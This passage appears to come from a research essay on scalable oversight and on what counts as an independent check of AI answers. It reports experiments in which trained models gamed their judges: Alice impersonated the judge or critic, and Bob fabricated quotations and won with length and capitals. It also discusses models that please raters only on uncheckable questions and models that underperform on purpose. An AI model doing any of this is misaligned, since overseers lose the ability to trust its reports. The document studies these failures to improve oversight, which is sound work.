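The update also shows that debate's apparent benefit depends on what it is compared with. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate seems to have helped this judge only by avoiding the harm that the consultant's advocacy caused. The Gemini judge, by contrast, improved from 0.719 with the solution alone to 0.906 after debate.

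In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained an improvement that hardly depended on the judge. They gave pairs of strong models expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. In a debate, each model defended its first answer. In the collaborative protocol, the models looked for the crux of their disagreement, and either could change its answer. Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time after collaboration, compared with 49.2% after debate and 19.6% without help. The debates added almost nothing, since picking one of the two original answers at random would have been right half the time.

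The models reached a consensus in at least 96% of cases, and the GPT-4o-mini judge adopted it in 605 of 607 cases. The gain therefore came from the stronger models' discussion, not the judge's scrutiny, so the method is limited by those models' honesty and competence. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models sincerely look for the truth, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which both models settle on the wrong answer. Before any discussion, the stronger model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average. Someone who knew from the models' track records which one was better could have done slightly better than the judge by believing that model.

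A reductionist would object that the judge had no independent reason to defer to the other models, because it had no record of their past successes. A judge that adopts nearly every consensus will also adopt nearly every false one.

### Training against a fixed judge

Deference becomes much riskier when a model's reward depends on the judge's verdict. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in the full paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's article. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the known answers only to measure its progress. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training and gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

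When the researchers left Bob out, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy rose briefly and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better. Alice learned to add remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did so about 90% of the time. The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

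With Bob, the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. So Bob recovered

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

or about 45% of the gap. The difference of two percentage points is small. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident, because they counted several answers to the same problem as independent.

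More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop, so a high peak is of little use if accuracy soon falls.

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, as in ordinary RLHF. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge often preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This happened even though seeing a correct solution beside a wrong one might have helped the judge notice the wrong one's faults.

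In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found a similar pattern in much smaller models trained on school mathematics without a critic. Across 12 pairings of a model with a judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points, but the judge's approval rate rose in every pairing where Wang recorded it. In the worst case, approval rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Even the best judge approved a solution that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

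Kenton and colleagues say that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Wang's results suggest that the judge's own ability matters more than the gap between the two. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less badly by the end. If the gap mattered more, a judge with a larger lead over the model should have taken at least as long to fool as one with a smaller lead, but it was fooled sooner in both of the comparisons Wang planned in advance. Still, 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and in most of them the judge was at least as large as the model.

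### Critics who learn to exploit the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and longer, and the judge took length as a sign of quality. Bob won almost every time, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they may also have kept Bob from explaining subtle mistakes. Even with a limit, he used bold type and capitals and quibbled over the wording of problems. Some versions of Bob had instructions to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. By the end of training they behaved just like the others, because Bob received more reward whenever Alice lost.

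Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't think Bob has to be honest. They compare him to a defence attorney who makes the best case for a client, guilty or not. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer, so Bob's attacks only need to push her towards correct solutions. This argument reasonably supports using the method to train Alice, but it gives the judge no reason to believe Bob.

In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a proposer and a critic against a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. These two results are compatible, because training depends on how much more reward right answers get than wrong ones. Suppose a judge without a critic approves 90% of right answers and 85% of convincing wrong ones. With an aggressive critic, it approves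 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, the judge's verdicts are correct 67.5% of the time without the critic and only 49.5% of the time with it. Yet the advantage of a right answer has grown from 5 percentage points to 25. By the formula for the optimum of training, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of a right answer over a wrong one are multiplied by

$$e^{0.05/0.1} \approx 1.6 \qquad\text{without the critic, and}\qquad e^{0.25/0.1} \approx 12 \qquad\text{with it.}$$

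So a model can become more reliable by learning from a judge that nobody should believe. But if the critic persuades the judge to reject right and wrong answers equally often, right answers lose their advantage and the model learns nothing about correctness.

A critic who gains nothing by winning tends to object when a solution is wrong, so a judge can do well just by believing the critic. Late in training, however, Bob objects to almost every solution. His objecting is then about equally likely whether Alice is right or wrong, so it leaves the odds that she is right roughly unchanged. The judge can't inherit knowledge from Bob just by trusting him, as a customer can from a pharmacist, because no one can inherit knowledge from a speaker who says the same thing whatever the facts are. To benefit from his objection, the judge has to check its content, for example by seeing whether the step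 Bob says is missing really is missing.

Kenton and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this. They weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. This easily swayed the judge, and its verdicts became less accurate. When Alice could answer Bob's criticism, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched what she had achieved with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals may therefore help a judge that can't check much alone, even though they made no difference in Elasky's experiments.

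A critic who knows the truth can still fail to persuade such a judge. In another test, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and trained only Bob. He learned to classify her solutions fairly well when trained on the true answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its rulings too erratic for Bob to learn from.

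Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had a model write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and studied the effect of selecting the solutions a weak judge liked best. On programming problems, stricter selection without a critic lowered accuracy. Adding a critic corrected this, but selecting the critic's most effective objections made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues, however, found in preliminary runs that critics that weren't trained alongside Alice helped no more than having no critic. The difference in methods could explain this, because selection can only pick from what a model already writes, whereas training can teach Alice new tricks that an untrained critic has never encountered. Arcadia Alignment also found that rebuttals helped on programming and logic problems but did harm on formal proofs.

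### Chains of judges

If each generation of models judges the next, trust in the latest model depends on every earlier step. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well such a chain might work. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model, and rated the players as chess organisations do. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

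$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

In one version of debate, the judge wins by choosing the right answer. On a set of factual questions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. This is encouraging because it suggests that developers could improve oversight by improving the judge.

A chain succeeds only if every step does, so Engels and colleagues multiplied the steps' probabilities of success. Five steps that each work 90% of the time would all work only about 59% of the time. They then considered a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general capability, a gap at which the better player would win about ten games in eleven. Even with the best number of steps, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate, where a judge choosing at random would get 50%. For three other games, including one in which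 the overseer looks for sabotage hidden in a program, they estimated rates between 9% and 14%.

These figures are rough. Engels and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier and measured general capability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which partly reflect what users like. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that failures at different steps are independent, but a model trained by a biased judge may learn the judge's bias. If the first judge scores confident accounts of how the body clears a drug higher, the model it trains may learn to write them and then reward them in its successor. Every judge could then approve the next model even though they all make the same mistake about the two drugs.

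## What counts as an independent check

If every judge in a chain of models can approve the next model despite the same mistake about two drugs, the developer needs evidence from outside the chain. An independent check is a test that does not rely on the raters' judgment and whose result can differ depending on whether they are right. A pharmacist who looks into the two drugs without seeing the ratings would provide such a check, because the pharmacist's findings would probably depend on whether the raters were right. A hundred more lay raters who like confident answers would not, because they would prefer answer A whether or not it was true.

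A verdict can be correct without being a check in this sense. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) describes submitting a sixty-page proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. (In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum.) A reviewer declined to look for a mistake, because claimed proofs of this result almost always contain one, and advised Fukui to translate the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The reviewer's low opinion turned out to be right, but it was based on earlier attempts and would have been the same if this proof had been sound. The translation was a check, because it forced Fukui to state a claim that the manuscript relied on but never proved.

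### What ten checks and three hundred checks can show

Suppose a model copies its raters exactly, so that its agreement with their held-out ratings reveals nothing about whether they are right. The developer now compares ten of its answers with answers that someone has verified in another way, and all ten match. Raters who are right 90% of the time would produce this result more often than raters who are right 60% of the time, by a factor of

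$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{0.6^{10}} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

A developer who began with even odds between the two kinds of rater should be about 98% confident that these raters are the better kind. Each mismatch weakens the evidence sharply. Nine matches out of ten favour the better kind by only about 10 to 1, eight favour it by 1.6 to 1, and seven favour the worse kind by nearly 4 to 1.

More checks are necessary to show that errors are rare. Suppose the developer picks 300 of the model's answers at random, verifies them all and finds no errors. If 1% of the model's answers were wrong, the chance of this result would be

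$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

If 300 checks find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident, in the usual statistical sense, that the error rate is below about 1%. One error would raise that limit to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks without an error.

The limit applies only to the kind of question the developer sampled. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out complete social science studies on four datasets, and three experts looked for critical failures, such as invented references or a question the data couldn't answer. When the agents worked without human approval, 72% of the studies failed. The rate was 64% for some datasets and 88% for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, about which researchers have published very little. These per-dataset rates are rough, since each comes from 25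 studies. Using fixed code for the calculations and requiring human approval at three points cut the overall rate to 16%. Both overall rates are averages over these four datasets, so neither describes the model in general.

The calculation also assumes that the check catches every error. If it misses half of them at random, 300 clean results show only that the error rate is below about 2%. If it can't detect a certain kind of error at all, no number of clean results puts a limit on how often that kind occurs.

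### What each kind of check relies on

| Kind of check | What settles the answer | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Experts outside the rater pool | The experts' own investigation | Their competence, and that they don't share the raters' mistakes |
| Computer-checked proof | A small program that tests each logical step | That program, and the people who wrote the formal statement |
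| Executed code | What the code does with chosen inputs | That the inputs cover the cases that matter |
| Forecasts settled by events | What happens later | The wording of the question, and whoever rules on the outcome |
| Measured outcomes | What happens to patients or other subjects | The measurement, and a fair comparison group |

Outside experts are the most widely available check, and the one most like the raters they check. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. Thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 resulting solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written which. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The referees often found a fault that a lay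 rater would very likely have missed: the solution treated routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes citing a paper that didn't contain the result it was cited for.

Still, as Fukui puts it, "the only check on referees was more referees," and referees can all make the same mistake, for instance if they all learned the same false lemma.

Computer-checked proofs depend much less on anyone's judgment. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the prime numbers. Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and the proof was more than 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, dozens of people had re-run the check on their own machines, several independently written programs had accepted the proof, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library had certified it. These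 checks would have given the same result whatever any rater thought of the proof. No journal referee took part, and Alpöge admitted to not yet having mastered the mathematics around the argument.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a basic theorem about functions, which holds that under certain conditions "there is some point at least as high as every point." If a translator reverses the order, the statement becomes "for every point, there is some point at least as high." This is trivially true, since every point is as high as itself, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of it. Fukui recounts a similar problem with an early Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis. It depended on an arbitrary value that the software assigned to the zeta function at a point where the function is undefined. If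 that value had been zero, the hypothesis as stated would have been trivially false.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore divides the checking between a program and a mathematician. It tests AI models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, and the program accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the statement supplied. (GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and four other models solved none.) An AI system had translated 18 of the statements into the formal language Lean, so Bloom, a mathematician, read each one to confirm that it matched the original problem. For those 18, no rater has to judge the proof, but the check still depends on Bloom having read the statement correctly.

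A formal proof also doesn't show whether a result is new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that experts reviewed AI answers to 700 conjectures listed as open and counted 13 as addressed. For eight of the 13, the solution was already in the literature.

Running a program shows only what it does with the inputs somebody thought to try. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied a set of 500 real software faults that AI systems try to repair, where a repair counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. Their stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 repairs that had passed the old ones (19.8%), and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the code had to handle passwords stored as numbers. The old tests ran correctly but used only text passwords, so 25 faulty repairs passed.

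Stronger tests can make the opposite error and reject correct answers. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that in 53 of the 500 tasks, Yu and colleagues found that their new tests required some peculiarity of the reference solution, and they revised or removed those tests before reporting results. A developer therefore has to ask whether a check can reject correct answers as well as whether it can accept wrong ones.

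When a model makes a forecast, nobody knows the outcome yet, so neither the raters nor the training data can have supplied it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. But checking forecasts against outcomes takes many questions. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If events of some type happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% will average 0.21 and one who always says 90% will average 0.25. Luck affects each question so much that this gap would reach twice its typical random error only after about 84 unrelated questions. Questions that settle within months also give little evidence about the accuracy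 of forecasts for the next thirty years.

Measured outcomes come closest to what a hospital wants to know. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, researchers randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI support increased detection by 29%, from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, without a significant rise in false positives. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the trial's separate analyses cover different groups and outcomes. In the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the rates were 6.1 with AI support and 5.1 without, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

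Finding more cancers is not decisive, because some might never have caused harm and the count leaves out any that the readers missed. The rate of cancers that appear between screenings is the measure least dependent on the readers' judgment, since these cancers come to light whether or not a reader noticed anything. The evidence on this measure is also the weakest. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not significant in a trial designed to show that AI support was no worse.

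### Automated evaluators and certificates

Experts can't review every answer, so some researchers try to build experts' standards into an automated judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI did this for AI answers about the news. The team interviewed senior practitioners about examples of AI output and turned the practitioners' reasoning into written rules. Other experts used the rules to label a sample of answers, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The team then adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the experts' labels.

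On held-out examples, two experts classified the sources that answers cited, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.83. The judge's F1 score against the experts' final labels was 0.81. On whether an answer was politically neutral, the experts' agreement was 0.72 and the judge's F1 score was 0.86. Giving a judge built on Claude the experts' rules raised its agreement with the experts on which sources were bad from 0.03 to 0.79.

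With this method, a developer relies on experts instead of lay raters. If the experts shared a mistake, the judge would learn it and score higher as a result. The comparison with the unguided judge has the same limit, because the experts' labels were the standard of success and the unguided judge had never seen their rules. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that expert consensus "is not the same as objective truth." Agreement among careful experts may be the best standard available for neutrality, but pharmacists who trained such a judge on drug interactions could test it against a better one, the results of clinical trials. The team's own work on factual accuracy, where such a test would be most useful, is at an earlier stage.

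Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, consider questions with no known answer, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. They use "warrant" to mean the range of circumstances in which a recommendation holds up, and estimate it by asking the model variations of the question. The resulting "reliance certificate" depends on where the model first changes its recommendation.

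| Where the model first changes its recommendation | Certificate |
|---|---|
| The same question, asked ten more times | No warrant |
| The same decision in different words, or with the options reversed | No warrant |
| Narrower cases, such as engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| Broader or related cases, such as high-school students | Basic warrant |
| Nowhere | Strong warrant |

The certificates measure something other than a model's stated confidence. Two models reported 100% confidence in their answers about whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat one, yet changed those answers when the researchers repeated the question. Across 100 questions, people tended to agree more on those where a model's certificate was stronger, with correlations between 0.145 and 0.585 for the seven models. Experts had sorted 40 other questions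 into the four categories beforehand, and the best model's certificates matched the experts' category 60% of the time.

Passing these tests is not an independent check, because they compare the model only with itself. A model that considered every pair of drugs safe would never change its recommendation and would receive the strongest certificate. Vardi and Sedoc themselves distinguish warrant from correctness, and they warn that trying too few variations can only make a certificate too favourable. The human agreement they used for validation is not an independent check either, since people may agree because they share a misconception. Failing is more informative than passing, because a user who finds that a model recommends whichever drug the question mentions first has a defeater for its recommendation, even without knowing the right answer.

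### Distinctions an evaluator cannot perceive

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a general reason why more testing by the same evaluators may not help. Let $P(s)$ be what an evaluator perceives when faced with case $s$, and let $g$ be any way of reaching a verdict from what the evaluator perceives. Then for any two cases,

$$P(s) = P(s') \;\Rightarrow\; g(P(s)) = g(P(s'))$$

An evaluator who can't tell two cases apart must give them the same verdict, so evaluators can test only for differences they can perceive. For example, two answers may look alike to a lay rater even though one names the liver enzyme that clears a drug and the other names the wrong enzyme. If they do, giving the rater clearer instructions to be accurate won't lead to different scores.

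A pass shows that a model can draw at least the distinctions the test requires, but not how many more it can draw. If a model can't tell two cases apart, it must respond to both in the same way, and an evaluator who can tell them apart will notice if they call for different responses. But a model that perceives more than its evaluator can behave as though it didn't. Drawing a distinction also doesn't guarantee a right answer. For example, a program that only repeats its input responds differently to every question without answering any of them.

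Another evaluator helps only if they can distinguish cases that nobody on the panel could distinguish before. Suppose one answer is confident and right, one is confident and wrong, one is cautious and right, and one is cautious and wrong. Lay raters can distinguish only the confident answers from the cautious ones, and adding a hundred more lay raters doesn't change that. A pharmacist who sorts answers only by whether they are right also sees just two groups, but the pharmacist and the lay raters together can tell all four answers apart. Mahran applies the same principle to sources of information about a model. A model's own written explanation of its answer doesn't add an independent source, but a log that the model can't alter does.

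This leads to a regress, because confirming that an evaluator perceives enough would take another evaluator who perceives more, and whose own limits would need confirming. Christiano and others described a related problem in 2021. A model trained to report what it knows might instead learn to report what its overseer would believe, and the two reports are the same whenever the overseer can judge correctly.

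The argument is sound, but it treats perception as all or nothing. A rater who picks the right enzyme 55% of the time does perceive something, and averaging the answers of many such raters would reveal the right enzyme if their mistakes were independent. Evaluators can also use instruments. A lay person can't see a drug building up in someone's blood but can read the number on a blood test. Proof checkers, running programs and clinical trials extend perception in a similar way. Their users only need to be able to tell apart the cases that matter, even if the model is sharper than they are in general.

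### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Developers most need to know how reliable a model is on questions that nobody can check. A score of 95% on checkable drug questions has two possible explanations. The first is that the model always gives the answer best supported by what it has learned, and is right on 95% of the uncheckable questions too. The second is that it gives the best-supported answer only where people can check and otherwise gives the answer raters like, so that it is right on 60% of the uncheckable questions, like the model that would have misled the hospital. Both explanations predict the same 95% on checkable questions, so the test leaves the odds between them unchanged, however many questions it includes. If the two were equally likely before the test, the developer should expect the model to be right on 77.5% of the uncheckable questions.

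A difference in behaviour of this sort requires the model to tell the two kinds of question apart. By Mahran's principle, a model that couldn't perceive any sign of whether people would be able to check an answer couldn't have learned to be accurate in one case and pleasing in the other. If evidence of this kind reduced the probability of the second explanation from 50% to 10%, the expected accuracy would rise to 91.5%. (The uncheckable questions might also simply be harder, which would lower accuracy even in a model that treated all questions alike.)

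Unfortunately, the two kinds are often easy to tell apart. A mathematics problem with a numerical answer looks very different from a request for advice about an elderly patient, and developers commonly train models on the former with automatic checks and on the latter with raters' preferences. A model that has learned to do what earns reward in each setting will behave differently in the two, even without any intention to deceive. A more capable model may also be better at recognising which setting it is in.

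Several kinds of evidence could support the extrapolation. A developer could sort questions by how long they take to check. Accuracy of 95% on those that take a minute, 94% on those that take a day and 94% on those that take a month would make it reasonable to expect only a small drop beyond that, but 95%, 88% and 75% would not. The developer could also use questions that the model would classify as uncheckable but whose answers the developer knows, such as the result of an unpublished drug trial. Sandwiching experiments have this form, and the unpublished solutions in *First Proof* served a similar purpose. It also helps to choose which answers to investigate only after the model has given them, because then the answers can't depend on which ones people will check. All these methods check some questions that seem uncheckable, and the developer still has to argue that the rest are similar.

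Evidence that training on one kind of question improves answers to the other would also help, but current research doesn't settle this. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) held the training recipe fixed and varied the questions and rewards. Adding conversational prompts to checkable ones preserved the improvement in mathematics and produced most of the improvement on open-ended tasks. But those tasks have no reference answers, and quality depends on what people prefer, so an improvement could mean that the answers became truer or that people liked them more.

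A developer can also alter the model and see what changes. Mahran discusses an experiment in which Tice and colleagues instructed models to underperform, then added random noise to their parameters. Scores rose in all 17 combinations of model and test, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the underlying ability. This is a promising way to detect that a model is performing below its ability. But the researchers recognised the improvement because they had the correct answers. If noise changed a model's answer to a question they couldn't check, they would learn that the answer was fragile but not which version was true.

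### Whether every claim needs a check

Requiring an independent check for everything people believe would be unreasonable. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) repeats John Hardwig's point that nobody has the time, ability or resources to master every subject, so everyone depends on what others tell them. A pharmacy customer trusts the pharmacist without checking, the pharmacist trusts clinical trials that other people ran, and the doctors who ran them trusted a laboratory to analyse the blood samples. If each of them had to check independently before believing anything, there would be almost no medical knowledge.

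Even mathematics works partly like this. Fukui cites research showing that mathematicians accept many results on testimony, without readers or referees verifying every step. This can let errors through. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky learned only years later that one of his important papers relied on a false lemma. Fukui explains that the error survived because nobody checks a trusted author's difficult arguments step by step. Still, it would be absurd to say that mathematicians know only the theorems they have checked themselves.

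This objection is strong against requiring every hearer to check every claim, but much weaker against requiring somebody to check a sample. Pharmacists took exams with known answers, and others have compared their advice with what happened to patients. Customers benefit from those comparisons without making them or even knowing about them. A developer can provide the same kind of support for a model, and for many kinds of question, 300 verified answers would be enough to learn a great deal.

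The objection has more force in fields where human experts also go largely unchecked. A historian's account of why a war began may never face a decisive test, yet people reasonably give it some weight. A model's account seems to deserve some weight too, if there is no evidence against the model's reliability. But other historians can read the same archives and have their own reasons to expose a mistake, whereas raters who have never seen the archives can't correct a model that has learned to please them. Marchal and colleagues would base trust in AI agents partly on demonstrable competence and falsifiability. A model's account of the war could be falsifiable to some extent if it cited documents that a historian could look up, even if nobody could verify its conclusion.
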